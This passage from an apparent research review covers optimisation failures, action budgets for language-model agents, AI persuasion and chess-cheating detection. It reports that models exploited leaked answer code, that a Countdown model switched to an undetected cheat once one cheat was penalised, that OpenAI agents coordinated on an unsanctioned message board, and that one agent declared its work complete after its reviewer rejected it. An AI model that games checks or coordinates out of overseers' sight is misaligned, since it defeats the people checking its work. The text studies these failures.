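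Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, which is worse for the designers than where they started, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the others are at zero.

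Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no upper limit. Roughly, the conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

For a designer of human-like agents, the attributes would be how closely the agent resembles people in areas such as speed, perception and coordination. Rewarding the agent for winning under a speed cap protects only the resemblance in speed. The first theorem implies that training will reduce the other resemblances wherever this helps the agent win. But it doesn't imply that they will all get much worse. The agent can't change an observation channel that its designer has fixed, and even the least human-like coordination possible in a game may be only a little better than a professional team's. The theorems also don't predict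 how much training will happen before the harm appears.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer either hold the omitted attributes fixed while the agent optimises the rest, or periodically revise the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. Holding an attribute fixed is hard when nobody has thought to list it. Revising the objective works only if the agent doesn't change faster than the designer can respond.

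### Staying close to people on average

A penalty on KL divergence from a human reference policy, like the one in the previous section, seems to avoid the need for a list because it covers every kind of departure from that policy. How the designer sets the penalty partly determines whether it also stops advantage from moving.

A cap on speed doesn't change the agent's best way to coordinate if the penalty rate λ is fixed, speed and coordination add separately to the agent's score, and the two are unrelated in human play. However, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust λ during training to keep the total divergence near a target. Speed and coordination then share one divergence budget, so an agent forced to be as slow as a person uses less of it on speed and can depart further from human play in coordination.

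An agent can also save its departures from human behaviour for when they matter most. Suppose it plays a 40-move game exactly as people do except on one move, where it always makes a choice that people make 0.1% of the time. The divergence on that move is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, but the average over the game is only about 0.17 per move.

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail much more badly when the score contains errors. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of what the agent does and X is the error. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur under the reference policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and *light-tailed* if it falls at least as fast as some exponential.

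An agent could copy people nearly all the time but, with probability 1/t, seek out an outcome whose error is at least t. This would raise its average score by about 1 or more, whatever t is. The table gives the resulting divergence when the chance of an error above t is 1/t² (heavy-tailed) or e^(−t) (light-tailed).

| Size of error sought, t | How often the agent seeks it | Divergence, heavy-tailed | Divergence, light-tailed |
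|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With heavy tails, the agent can shrink the divergence by seeking larger errors less often. It can therefore reach an arbitrarily high score while staying arbitrarily close to human behaviour, without doing anything more valuable than the people it copies. With light tails, seeking larger errors less often does not keep the divergence small. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the agent can achieve arbitrarily high true value when the penalty is weak enough.

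*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of failure. As the tail of the error gets heavier, optimising the score harder first becomes useless and then reduces the true value. Assuming that the error is independent of the goal is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate it. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome when the goal and the error are both light-tailed. They also construct a case with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error in which too much optimisation does harm.

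In practice the danger may be smaller than the theorem suggests. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text for use in training, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models overrated. If 1% of an agent's outputs had been the best text they found, its average score would have risen by less than 0.03, with a divergence of 13.35.

A bounded score also prevents this failure. An agent that scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss can't gain a thousand points from one rare outcome, so the theorem gives little reason to worry about chess or Go. It is more relevant to games with open-ended points, but only if the score distribution has heavy tails. But a bounded score doesn't stop an agent from concentrating its departures on a few decisive moves.

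### Loopholes that people seldom look for

Some rules work only because people rarely test them. Suppose a game has a loophole that a player stumbles on once in a million games. Someone who plays 10,000 games has about a 1% chance of ever finding it. An agent that plays 10 million games, as the most experienced AlphaStar agents did, should find it about ten times. If the loophole increases the agent's reward, training then makes the agent more likely to use it again, possibly until it does so regularly.

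Together, the players of a popular game also play an enormous number of games, and may well find the same loophole as an AI agent. The organisers can then close it, and some players will refuse to use it. A new training environment has not yet had a period of use in which people could find and close its loopholes.

A loophole differs from an unfamiliar strategy because it lets an agent get the score without doing the task. When AlphaZero retreated its queen to the corner, the unfamiliar move helped it win at chess, which is what its designers wanted. Kwa and colleagues mention an agent that used a loophole in a racing game to score highly without completing the course. People also use loopholes. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

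Exploiting loopholes can account for much of an agent's apparent success. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained models on programming tasks in which copies of the correct code had accidentally been left accessible. In one early run, models used these copies in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. A limit on typing speed would not have prevented this. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified and protected the tests from tampering.

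### Penalising one loophole

The number game Countdown provides an unusually clear test of whether closing one loophole moves an agent to another. The player gets several whole numbers and must combine them, using each once, in a calculation that equals a target. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model with 8 billion parameters had to return an answer and a short program to check it. It earned full reward if the answer passed the check the model had written.

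The model could therefore cheat by making the check pass everything, deleting the rule about using each number once, or replacing the problem with an easier one. The researchers first primed it with examples so that it would try these cheats. At that stage it cheated in 4.7% of its answers and deleted the rule in 1.6%.

With no countermeasure, the trained model made the check pass everything in most of its answers. Ward and colleagues then added a penalty for this cheat only. The model completely stopped using the cheat, but it now deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who could detect only the penalised cheat might have concluded that the model was honest.

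In another run, the researchers kept rewarding the detectable cheat during training, and the model used it in up to 38% of its answers. The other cheats did not become more common, so they evidently spread only when the easiest one is no longer rewarded.

An even simpler experiment shows how small the change in behaviour can be. A tiny model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". Without a penalty, it often used both "indeed" and "actually". When the researchers penalised all of these words except "indeed", it used "indeed" consistently.

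Ward and colleagues chose settings where they knew penalties fail, and they did not measure how often penalties fail elsewhere. Penalties worked better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced this version of the game. It penalised a slightly smaller model by a flat amount whenever it detected cheating, and the model's rate of honest solutions recovered and kept rising. The results probably differ because a model penalised for every cheat can turn only to the honest solution, while a model penalised for one cheat can switch to another. However, the two papers used different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

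Ward and colleagues also tried keeping the detector out of the score. They added two removable sets of parameters to the model. Answers that the detector flagged changed only one set, and all other answers changed both. After training, the researchers removed the set that had learned from flagged answers. Cheating of every sort fell to nearly zero, and in a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. Avoiding the detector did not raise the model's score, so training did not push it towards the cheats that the detector missed. However, useful skills can end up in the removed parameters, and the model sometimes solved fewer problems than one trained with a plain penalty.

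### Shorter answers, more confidence

The shift can happen without cheating. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) limited an ordinary behaviour, the length of a language model's answers. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write answers that a second model scored highly, and subtracted points for length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths, one of which was zero.

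The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of free-response factual questions. Its results on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, training didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one trait to another that the scoring model also rewards. A more mundane possibility is that the length penalty directly discouraged expressing doubt and working through the question, since both take up words. The model might then have sounded more confident even if the scoring model did not reward confidence. One could separate the explanations by asking the original model for equally short answers and measuring their confidence and accuracy. Either way, limiting one trait changed others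 that the designer had not chosen to change.

The researchers also prove that some tests can't detect such a shift. Developers often check a correction to the score on a fixed collection of answers, but the shift appears only in the answers that the retrained model writes. On the fixed collection, a correction that works and one that only moves the problem can look identical, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to tell the two apart. Similarly, a game designer who tests a new cap on replays of old agents can see which actions the cap would have blocked, but not what a retrained agent would do instead.

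Some limits reduce an agent's performance so little that it has almost nothing to recover. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) suppressed words such as "wait" and "hmm" while a small reasoning model solved maths problems. The model's answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter, and its accuracy barely changed. The researchers applied this limit after training, so training could not shift the model's effort elsewhere.

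### Shifts and leftovers in game agents

Most of the evidence from video games shows existing advantages that remained after speed or precision was capped. The Capture the Flag agents had finished training before researchers impaired their tagging, so their navigation and teamwork can't have improved in response. OpenAI Five already worked as a team before OpenAI lengthened its reaction delay, and AlphaStar's designers gave it its view of the whole map.

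The AlphaStar experiment with different action limits comes closer to showing growth, because each agent trained under its own limit. But a rating doesn't show which abilities the training effort went into. Vinyals and colleagues also say that superhuman abilities in earlier StarCraft bots made certain strategies unworkable. If that is right, a cap may change which strategies succeed even when no training effort moves between abilities.

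The Lunar Lander agents provide the most direct comparison. Agents with limits on timing and perception left the controls alone less often than people did, while unlimited agents did so as often as people. Limiting some aspects of the agents' behaviour therefore moved another aspect away from the human level. It's unclear whether this was an advantage, since using the controls more often doesn't necessarily mean flying better.

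In a stronger test, researchers would train several agents from scratch at each of several speed caps, with the same number of games for each agent. They would then score all the agents on tasks where speed doesn't matter, such as agreeing on a target without communicating. If scores rose as the cap tightened, that would mean coordination had grown. Level scores would mean it had persisted without growing, and falling scores would suggest it had depended on speed.

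## Rate limits and action budgets for language-model agents

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five acted several times a second, in games that fixed how much any one action could do. In a language-model agent, the model chooses an action, often a *tool call* such as a web search or a command to run on a computer. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Developers cap how many requests, tokens, steps or hours such an agent may use, or how much money it may spend, but they seldom cap how fast it reacts.

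### How the caps work

A rate limit can work as an allowance that refills. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers who pay to use its Claude models, describes a method called a token bucket. Suppose the bucket holds up to B requests and refills at r requests a second. Each request takes one out, and the service refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. In t seconds, a customer can send at most

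B + rt

requests. If B is 60 and r is 1, a customer who starts with a full bucket can send 120 requests in the first minute, but only 60 in each minute after that. Waiting therefore pays for a burst, as it did under AlphaStar's windowed caps. A smaller bucket leaves less to save up. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, which would rule out most bursts.

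Anthropic also limits tokens per minute, but text it has stored from an earlier request generally doesn't count toward the limit. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from storage.

Limits on steps or tool calls usually apply to one attempt at a task. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each tool its own budget of calls and ended the run once the agent had used up any one budget. A wall-clock limit counts all the time since the start, including time the agent spends waiting for a program to finish. Anthropic's standard monthly spending caps range from $500 to $200,000, and a customer who reaches one has to wait for the next month or arrange a higher limit.

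Software outside the model enforces all of these limits. Telling a model its budget restrains it much less. The models in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) had a limit on tool calls in their instructions and systematically exceeded it. Some often did so even when the stated price was above $50 a call.

### Cost, safety and human pace

Anthropic says its rate limits are meant to prevent misuse, manage capacity, reduce accidental overspending and share resources fairly. They are not based on how fast people work. Even the lowest standard tier lets a customer generate 100,000 tokens a minute with Claude Fable 5.2, far more than anyone could write.

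Researchers often limit agents to save money. *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, limited each run to 12 hours "for practical reasons". A 12-hour run with OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) based their limits on human performance. They measured how long skilled debaters took to reply and how much they wrote, then held AI persuaders to similar reply times and lengths.

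### What one action can do

A cap on actions assumes that an agent's action and a person's action are about the same size. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* by recording 48 people and four agent systems on 16 office tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. People averaged 981.1 actions per task, and agents averaged 33.8.

The agents took fewer steps mainly because they wrote programs for almost everything, even design work. A person who cleans up a spreadsheet by hand may need hundreds of clicks, while an agent can write one script that changes every row. A cap set at the human average would allow these agents 29 times as many actions as they used.

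The human figure also depends on how researchers count actions. The raw recordings contained 5,831.1 actions per person, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 981.1 by merging consecutive key presses and scrolls. Even after merging, one human action might enter a short phrase, while one agent action might write an entire file. The agents were also from 2025 and often did worse work than the people. But on tasks that both completed, agents took 96.4% fewer actions.

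An agent limited to 60 actions an hour can start 60 scripts in that hour. If each script performs 5,000 operations, the total is 300,000 operations an hour. A tighter cap on actions would give the agent more reason to put its work into scripts.

Working hours are no easier to compare between agents and people. In *Buildrix* (2026), a set of building-engineering tasks, agents took nine minutes on average, while engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per task. The agents' mean score was 78, and the engineers' was 84. A limit of one working day would have stopped most of the engineers and none of the agents. However, the comparison covered only eight tasks and relied on the engineers' own reports of their time.

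### Per agent, per task or per operator

An operator (the person or company running the agents) can run many copies of an agent, so a cap has to specify what it applies to. The table shows how many actions an hour a cap of 60 allows when one operator has 1,000 copies.

| The cap applies to | All copies on one task | Copies spread over 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Each task | 60 | 3,000 |
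| Each operator | 60 | 60 |

An operator can get around a per-agent cap by running more copies of the agent, and around a per-task cap by splitting the work into more tasks. A per-operator cap prevents both, provided the service can tell when two accounts belong to the same operator. Anthropic sets limits for each organisation, which can then set lower limits for its individual workspaces. The organisation's limit still applies if the workspace limits add up to more.

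We can infer little about how any single agent behaves from a per-operator cap. One copy could use all 60 actions in a few seconds while the other 999 wait. If the copies shared the allowance equally, each would act about once every 17 hours, which is also very different from a person's pace.

### More copies or more hours

Whether copies help depends on whether an agent still makes progress late in a run. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OWE-Bench* with engineering tasks such as speeding up databases and designing an aircraft. On five tasks, they ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either once with the full time limit or twice with half the limit each. From the two short runs, they submitted the attempt that scored better on the examples the agent could see. The long run won by 5.7 points on a scale where 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. It would still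 have won by 3.4 points if they had picked the better short run with hindsight.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports the opposite on a task about classifying points in a network. Agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while the better of two independent six-hour attempts scored about 57.6, so a fresh attempt raised the score more than six extra hours did. However, the six-hour scores came from runs planned for twelve hours, and agents that knew they had only six might have paced themselves differently.

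Copies save calendar time in either case. Twenty agents working for six hours put in 120 agent-hours, or three 40-hour weeks for one person.

They can also share what they find. In the same study, pairs of agents that could communicate reached 75.5 with 120 agent-hours, compared with 71.4 for agents working alone. The benefit of communicating is uncertain, because there were only ten pairs and a fitted curve predicted a small lead for the solo agents.

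Much larger groups of agents already exist. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated for several days through a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the board over a week. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages.

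That is about 58 messages per agent, or one every three hours if spread evenly over the week. People send messages faster than that, so capping each agent at human speed would not have restricted this communication.

### When a larger budget helps

A cap limits an agent's results only if the agent would otherwise have exceeded it. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research questions over several turns, allowed 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 improved success, and far fewer attempts failed because they ran out of steps. Raising it to 15 made little further difference, because the remaining failures came mostly from mishandling evidence.

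The right number of steps varies widely with the task. *SceneActBench* (2026) tested agents on three-dimensional scenes and found that raising the limit from 10 steps to 150 improved overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points and changed the systems' ranking. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51.3 points on average, while scores on tasks with jointed objects barely changed. The results for shorter limits come from scoring long runs at earlier points, so the agents didn't know about those limits.

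Extra time helps most when an agent has to try something to find out whether it works. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks an agent to write exercises of the right difficulty for another model. One agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 when its time limit went from 45 minutes to 180. The agent could measure an exercise's difficulty only by running the other model on it, and the longer limit left time to do that and make changes.

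Other agents leave most of a large allowance unused. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of difficult web-search questions. With at most 10 searches and 10 page visits, it answered 10.3% correctly. With 100 of each, it answered 12.6% correctly but made only about 14 searches and one or two page visits per question. When the software showed the agent how much of its budget remained, it scored 12.8% with the limit of 10, about the same as it had with the limit of 100 and no such display.

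*AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a test of generating research ideas, allowed up to 20 tool calls, and the five models tested averaged between 4.2 and 7.7. How much of the budget a model used didn't predict whether a larger budget helped it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents several days on two research projects. Both runs spent less than half the money allotted for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

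Making agents keep working doesn't always improve their scores. When *PaperBench* removed the option to stop early and rewrote the instructions to encourage work in small steps, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

A limit can also change an agent's behaviour without stopping it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher when told eight, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours and no run reached its limit. When told four, it often stopped after about an hour. Opus had planned its work around the stated time, so lowering a time limit can reduce an agent's effort as well as its available hours.

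GLM-5.3, another model, worked for the same number of hours and got the same score whether it was allowed eight hours or sixteen. The same limit can therefore handicap even two language models by different amounts.

### People and agents with the same hours

METR's RE-Bench compared people and agents on seven machine-learning research tasks in 2024. Agents did better under short time limits, but people overtook them when both had more time.

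*PaperBench* found the same pattern in 2025. Eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning tried to reproduce four papers. Agents running o1 were ahead at first, but made little progress after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they had to read and understand the paper, but were ahead after 24 hours.

Those hours were not fully equal. People recorded their working time on a timesheet and could spread it over four weeks, so they could sleep and think about the problem between sessions, while the agents ran without a break. People could also use AI assistants, and their score was the best of three attempts, while the agents' score was an average. These differences favoured the people, but their recorded hours included time when their machines ran experiments unattended.

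*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, calls these comparisons dated. It notes that the best score on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. In the AtCoder programming finals, run under human contest rules, a human won narrowly in 2025 and an AI won easily in 2026.

People and agents performed more similarly in a more recent comparison, *AppSci-Bench* (2026). Two people attempted each task, building an AI application for a simulated business client with a soft limit of four hours. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 scored below the stronger person on most tasks, but neither people nor agents were consistently ahead. The people could use an assistant based on the same model, so the comparison measures what a person adds to the model more than what a person can do alone. It also doesn't track scores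 hour by hour, so it doesn't show whether people still gain more than agents from extra time.

The ranking among agents also changes with the time limit. Cole and colleagues ran six models on tasks with full time limits of 4 to 18 hours, giving them between 1/128 of the full time and all of it. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. Each doubling of the time added about 5 points for the two GPT models, while for the two Claude models it added about 2 points at the shortest limits and 10 at the longest.

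*ScienceIDE* (2026) shows a similar reversal on shorter scientific tasks. Astra had solved 49.6% of them after ten minutes and Fable 25.9%, but Fable overtook Astra after about 31 minutes.

A fast start followed by a plateau distinguished an agent from people in 2025 but distinguishes one agent from another in 2026, so it isn't a reliable sign of a machine. Any claim that an agent matches people under an equal budget needs to state the budget's size, because the same agent might be ahead at one hour and behind at thirty.

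### Persuasion at human speed

Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the few sets of persuasion experiments that held language models to human speed and compared them with experts. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

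The AI persuaders changed people's views more than the debaters did. The AI also wrote over five times as much per message and replied almost instantly. To try to close the gap, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also slowed and shortened the AI's replies.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
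|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| AI with human-like replies | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6). This is strong evidence that speed and length together accounted for the AI's lead over the coached debaters. The experiment can't separate their effects because the researchers changed both at once. Testing long, slow messages and short, instant ones would show which mattered.

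The delay was easy to enforce, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore adjusted each model's target every day. If the debaters' average was E, and a model had completed a share p of its conversations with an average of M words per message, the next target was

(E − pM) / (1 − p)

With E at 51, a model that averaged 57 words per message over the first half of its conversations would get a target of 45 for the rest. This matched only the average message length, so a model could still write a long message at a crucial moment.

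Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the unrestricted AI's lead to the number of factual claims it made. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so making more claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

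The tie between the coached debaters and the restricted AI is harder to explain by the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. It also had more turns in which to make them, 6.4 per conversation compared with 4.7. Either the debaters did something else that made up the difference, or extra claims help less than the overall pattern suggests. The link between claims and persuasion is also a correlation, since nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same.

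The experiment limited models that had already been trained. A model optimised to persuade within 50 words might learn to choose its claims better and regain some of its lead, just as the retrained agents in Capture the Flag adapted to their delay. The human debaters were also restricted, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer, which probably slowed them down.

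In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional fundraisers by 6.6 pence. The AI had no speed or length limits, so it's unclear how much of its lead would remain at human pace.

### Budgets as a safeguard and as a definition

The case for budgets is strongest when the aim is to limit harm. A spending cap on an operator limits the total its agents can consume, however many copies it runs and however capable they are. A low enough rate limit also gives people time to check the work. If a reviewer needs two minutes per action, two reviewers can check every action when the whole operator is capped at 60 actions an hour. An operator running 1,000 copies would need 2,000 reviewers if each copy had its own cap of 60.

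This assumes that two minutes is enough for a review, which it may not be when an action starts a script and the reviewer has to work out what the script will do. For safety it makes more sense to cap effects directly, such as payments made, records changed or messages sent outside the organisation, and to count them across all copies of the agent. Even then, the first permitted action may be harmful.

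An action budget is not a good definition of human-likeness in any sense of the term. Like a cap on speed, it doesn't keep an agent within human ability. A person can also write a script that performs thousands of operations, so a large effect from one action doesn't show that the author isn't human.

Budgets are even less effective at making an agent's behaviour typical of people. The restricted AI persuaders wrote at human speed and length, were as persuasive as the coached debaters, and were rated 7.5 points more human-like than the unrestricted AI. But they made about one checkable claim every 30 words, compared with about one every 60 for the coached debaters.

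## Detecting inhuman play from the record

Researchers had to count the factual claims in the transcripts to see how densely the restricted AI persuaders used them. Chess organisers study game records for a similar reason. A player who secretly gets moves from an engine still moves the pieces at an ordinary speed, so investigators look for signs of the engine in the moves.

Any test for inhuman play depends on a working definition of humanlike play, because its designer has to choose which statistics to expect from a person. The main chess test defines it as play typical of people with a given rating, so the same moves may be unremarkable from a world champion but very suspicious from a club player.

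### Predicting how often a player matches the engine

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, designed the best-known test and advises FIDE, the International Chess Federation. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives the rates at which people should choose the same move as the engine Stockfish 16. They are 39% for a player rated 1400, about 50% at 2100, and 61% at 2800. The range is narrow partly because some moves are obvious. If everyone finds the best move in a fifth of positions, the rates in the other positions run from about 24% to 51%.

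A high rate of matches with an engine's moves does little by itself to prove cheating. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater* describes the first cheating scandal at the top level of chess, in which an accuser named Danailov offered a "proof" involving the engine Fritz. Nobody could check it properly because it was unclear how long Fritz had spent on each move, how many of the player's moves were forced, or what match rate was normal for an elite grandmaster.

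Regan's full test deals with these problems by calculating an expectation for every position:

1. An engine values each legal move. A move's loss is the difference between its value and that of the best move.
2. The player's rating determines three numbers, which represent strategic judgement, reliability in tactical positions and, roughly, shallowness of thought.
3. The model combines these numbers with the losses to give each move a probability.
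4. Regan adds up the probabilities to find how often such a player should match the engine and how much value they should lose.
5. He compares these figures with the player's actual moves.

In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) says he fitted the model to in-person games at classical time limits from 2010 to 2019, mostly between players with nearly equal ratings. The model contains no knowledge of chess apart from the values of the moves.

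In step 3, the probability of each inferior move is a power of the best move's probability, p. Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the model assigns the second and third the powers 2 and 4. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so

p + p² + p⁴ = 1

This makes p about 0.57. The player should choose the best move 57% of the time, the second 32% and the third 11%. A stronger player would have higher powers on the inferior moves. Powers of 3 and 9, for example, give 67%, 30% and 3%.

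Write pᵢ,ₜ for the probability of move i in position t, and δᵢ,ₜ for its loss. Move 1 is the engine's first choice. The two quantities that *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* defines are then, in total over all positions,

expected matches = Σₜ p₁,ₜ

expected loss = Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢ,ₜ δᵢ,ₜ

The second is useful because a player can miss the engine's first choice and still play a move almost as good. In about 8% to 10% of positions, several moves are equally good.

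### Working out a z-score

A *z-score* measures how far a result is from its expected value, in standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of chance results). For the number of matches, M, Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the formula as

z = (M − Σ pₜ) / √(Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ))

where pₜ is the chance of a match in position t.

Suppose a player faces 250 positions and has a 52% chance of matching the engine in each. The expected number of matches is 130. If the positions are independent, the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 7.9. A player who matches the engine 160 times (64%) is 30 matches, or 3.8 standard deviations, above expectation. Among 100,000 honest players, about 7 would score at least that high by chance.

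That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. A player's decisions aren't independent, since one plan may determine several moves, and Regan corrects for this. If the correction increased the standard deviation by 15%, z would fall to 3.3, which about 48 in 100,000 honest players would reach.

The difficulty of the positions matters even more. If they were easy enough for a typical player of that rating to match the engine 56% of the time, z would be only about 2.5, and more than 500 honest players in 100,000 would score as high. According to Regan, his full test most often shows that a suspected player had unusually clear-cut positions.

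The full test takes hours of computation per game, so FIDE's procedure begins with a quicker screening test. It compares players with broad averages and scores them on a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. An honest player has about a 1-in-30,000 chance of scoring above 70. But prize events produce nearly 100,000 player records a year, so about three such scores are expected even if nobody cheats. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s scored 75 but won only four points in nine games.

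Screening also guards against biased complaints. An engine's top move often changes as it calculates, and a suspicious opponent may count a match if the player's move was on top at any moment. The opponent may also select only the stretch of a game that matches best. Regan's software runs the engine for a fixed amount of analysis and by default covers every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

### How many flagged players have cheated

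An honest player has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of a z-score of 4 or higher. The odds that a player with that score cheated also depend on how common cheating is, so they aren't necessarily 32,000 to 1.

Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online. The table applies these rates to 100,000 players, on the assumption that the test flags half of the cheats at either threshold. In practice, a lower threshold would catch more.

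| Share of players who cheat | Flagged players who cheated, z of 2.5 or more | Flagged players who cheated, z of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 61% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.6% | 76% |
| 1 in 200 | 29% | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 99.7% |

About 620 in 100,000 honest players would score above the lower threshold of 2.5. In an in-person event, nearly everyone flagged would be innocent. FIDE therefore gives weight to a score of 2.5 only alongside other evidence, such as something found at the venue. Regan says statistics alone might justify a judgement at a score of 5, which an honest player reaches about once in 3.5 million tests.

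Testing the same player repeatedly also raises the risk of a false alarm. If an organiser tests an honest player after each of 20 tournaments and accepts a 1% risk each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

Turk and Polson propose a test that avoids this problem. The evidence against a player starts at 1, and each new game multiplies it. An ordinary game multiplies it by less than 1 (0.64 for a game at the midpoint of honest play), while a game as unusual as the strangest 1% of honest games multiplies it by about 4.5. The organiser flags the player if the evidence ever reaches 100. Because the average multiplier for an honest player is at most 1, the chance of ever flagging an honest player is at most 1%, however many games the organiser checks.

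### Short records

Even a large advantage is hard to distinguish from luck in one game. Suppose a player should match the engine 52% of the time but matches it 60%. The expected z-score grows with the square root of the number of positions, from about 1 after 40 positions to 2.5 after 250 and 5 after 1,000.

Turk and Polson found the same pattern in simulated games. When they compared an honest game with an assisted one, their measure rated the assisted game as more suspicious 53% of the time for slight assistance and 71% for heavy assistance, where guessing would give 50%. Over matches of up to 60 games, the test flagged 98% of the heavily assisted players, typically after 14 games, but it had little chance of detecting slight assistance. It flagged none of 400 honest players.

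These results don't show how well the test would work on real players, because Turk and Polson generated the assisted games with the same pattern their test was designed to find.

### Timing and consistency

Regan's 2024 version of the model didn't use the time players spent on each move, because many records don't include it. Online platforms do have this information. According to Chess Arena, Chess.com compares the time a player takes with the difficulty of the moves, and looks at the player's browser behaviour.

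Thinking time can help reveal inhuman play because people usually think longer when a decision is harder. That is why Allie's long pauses over obvious moves looked odd, and no limit on speed would make them less likely. But a person may also pause over an obvious move, perhaps to plan the next one or because the phone rang, so a single odd delay is very weak evidence.

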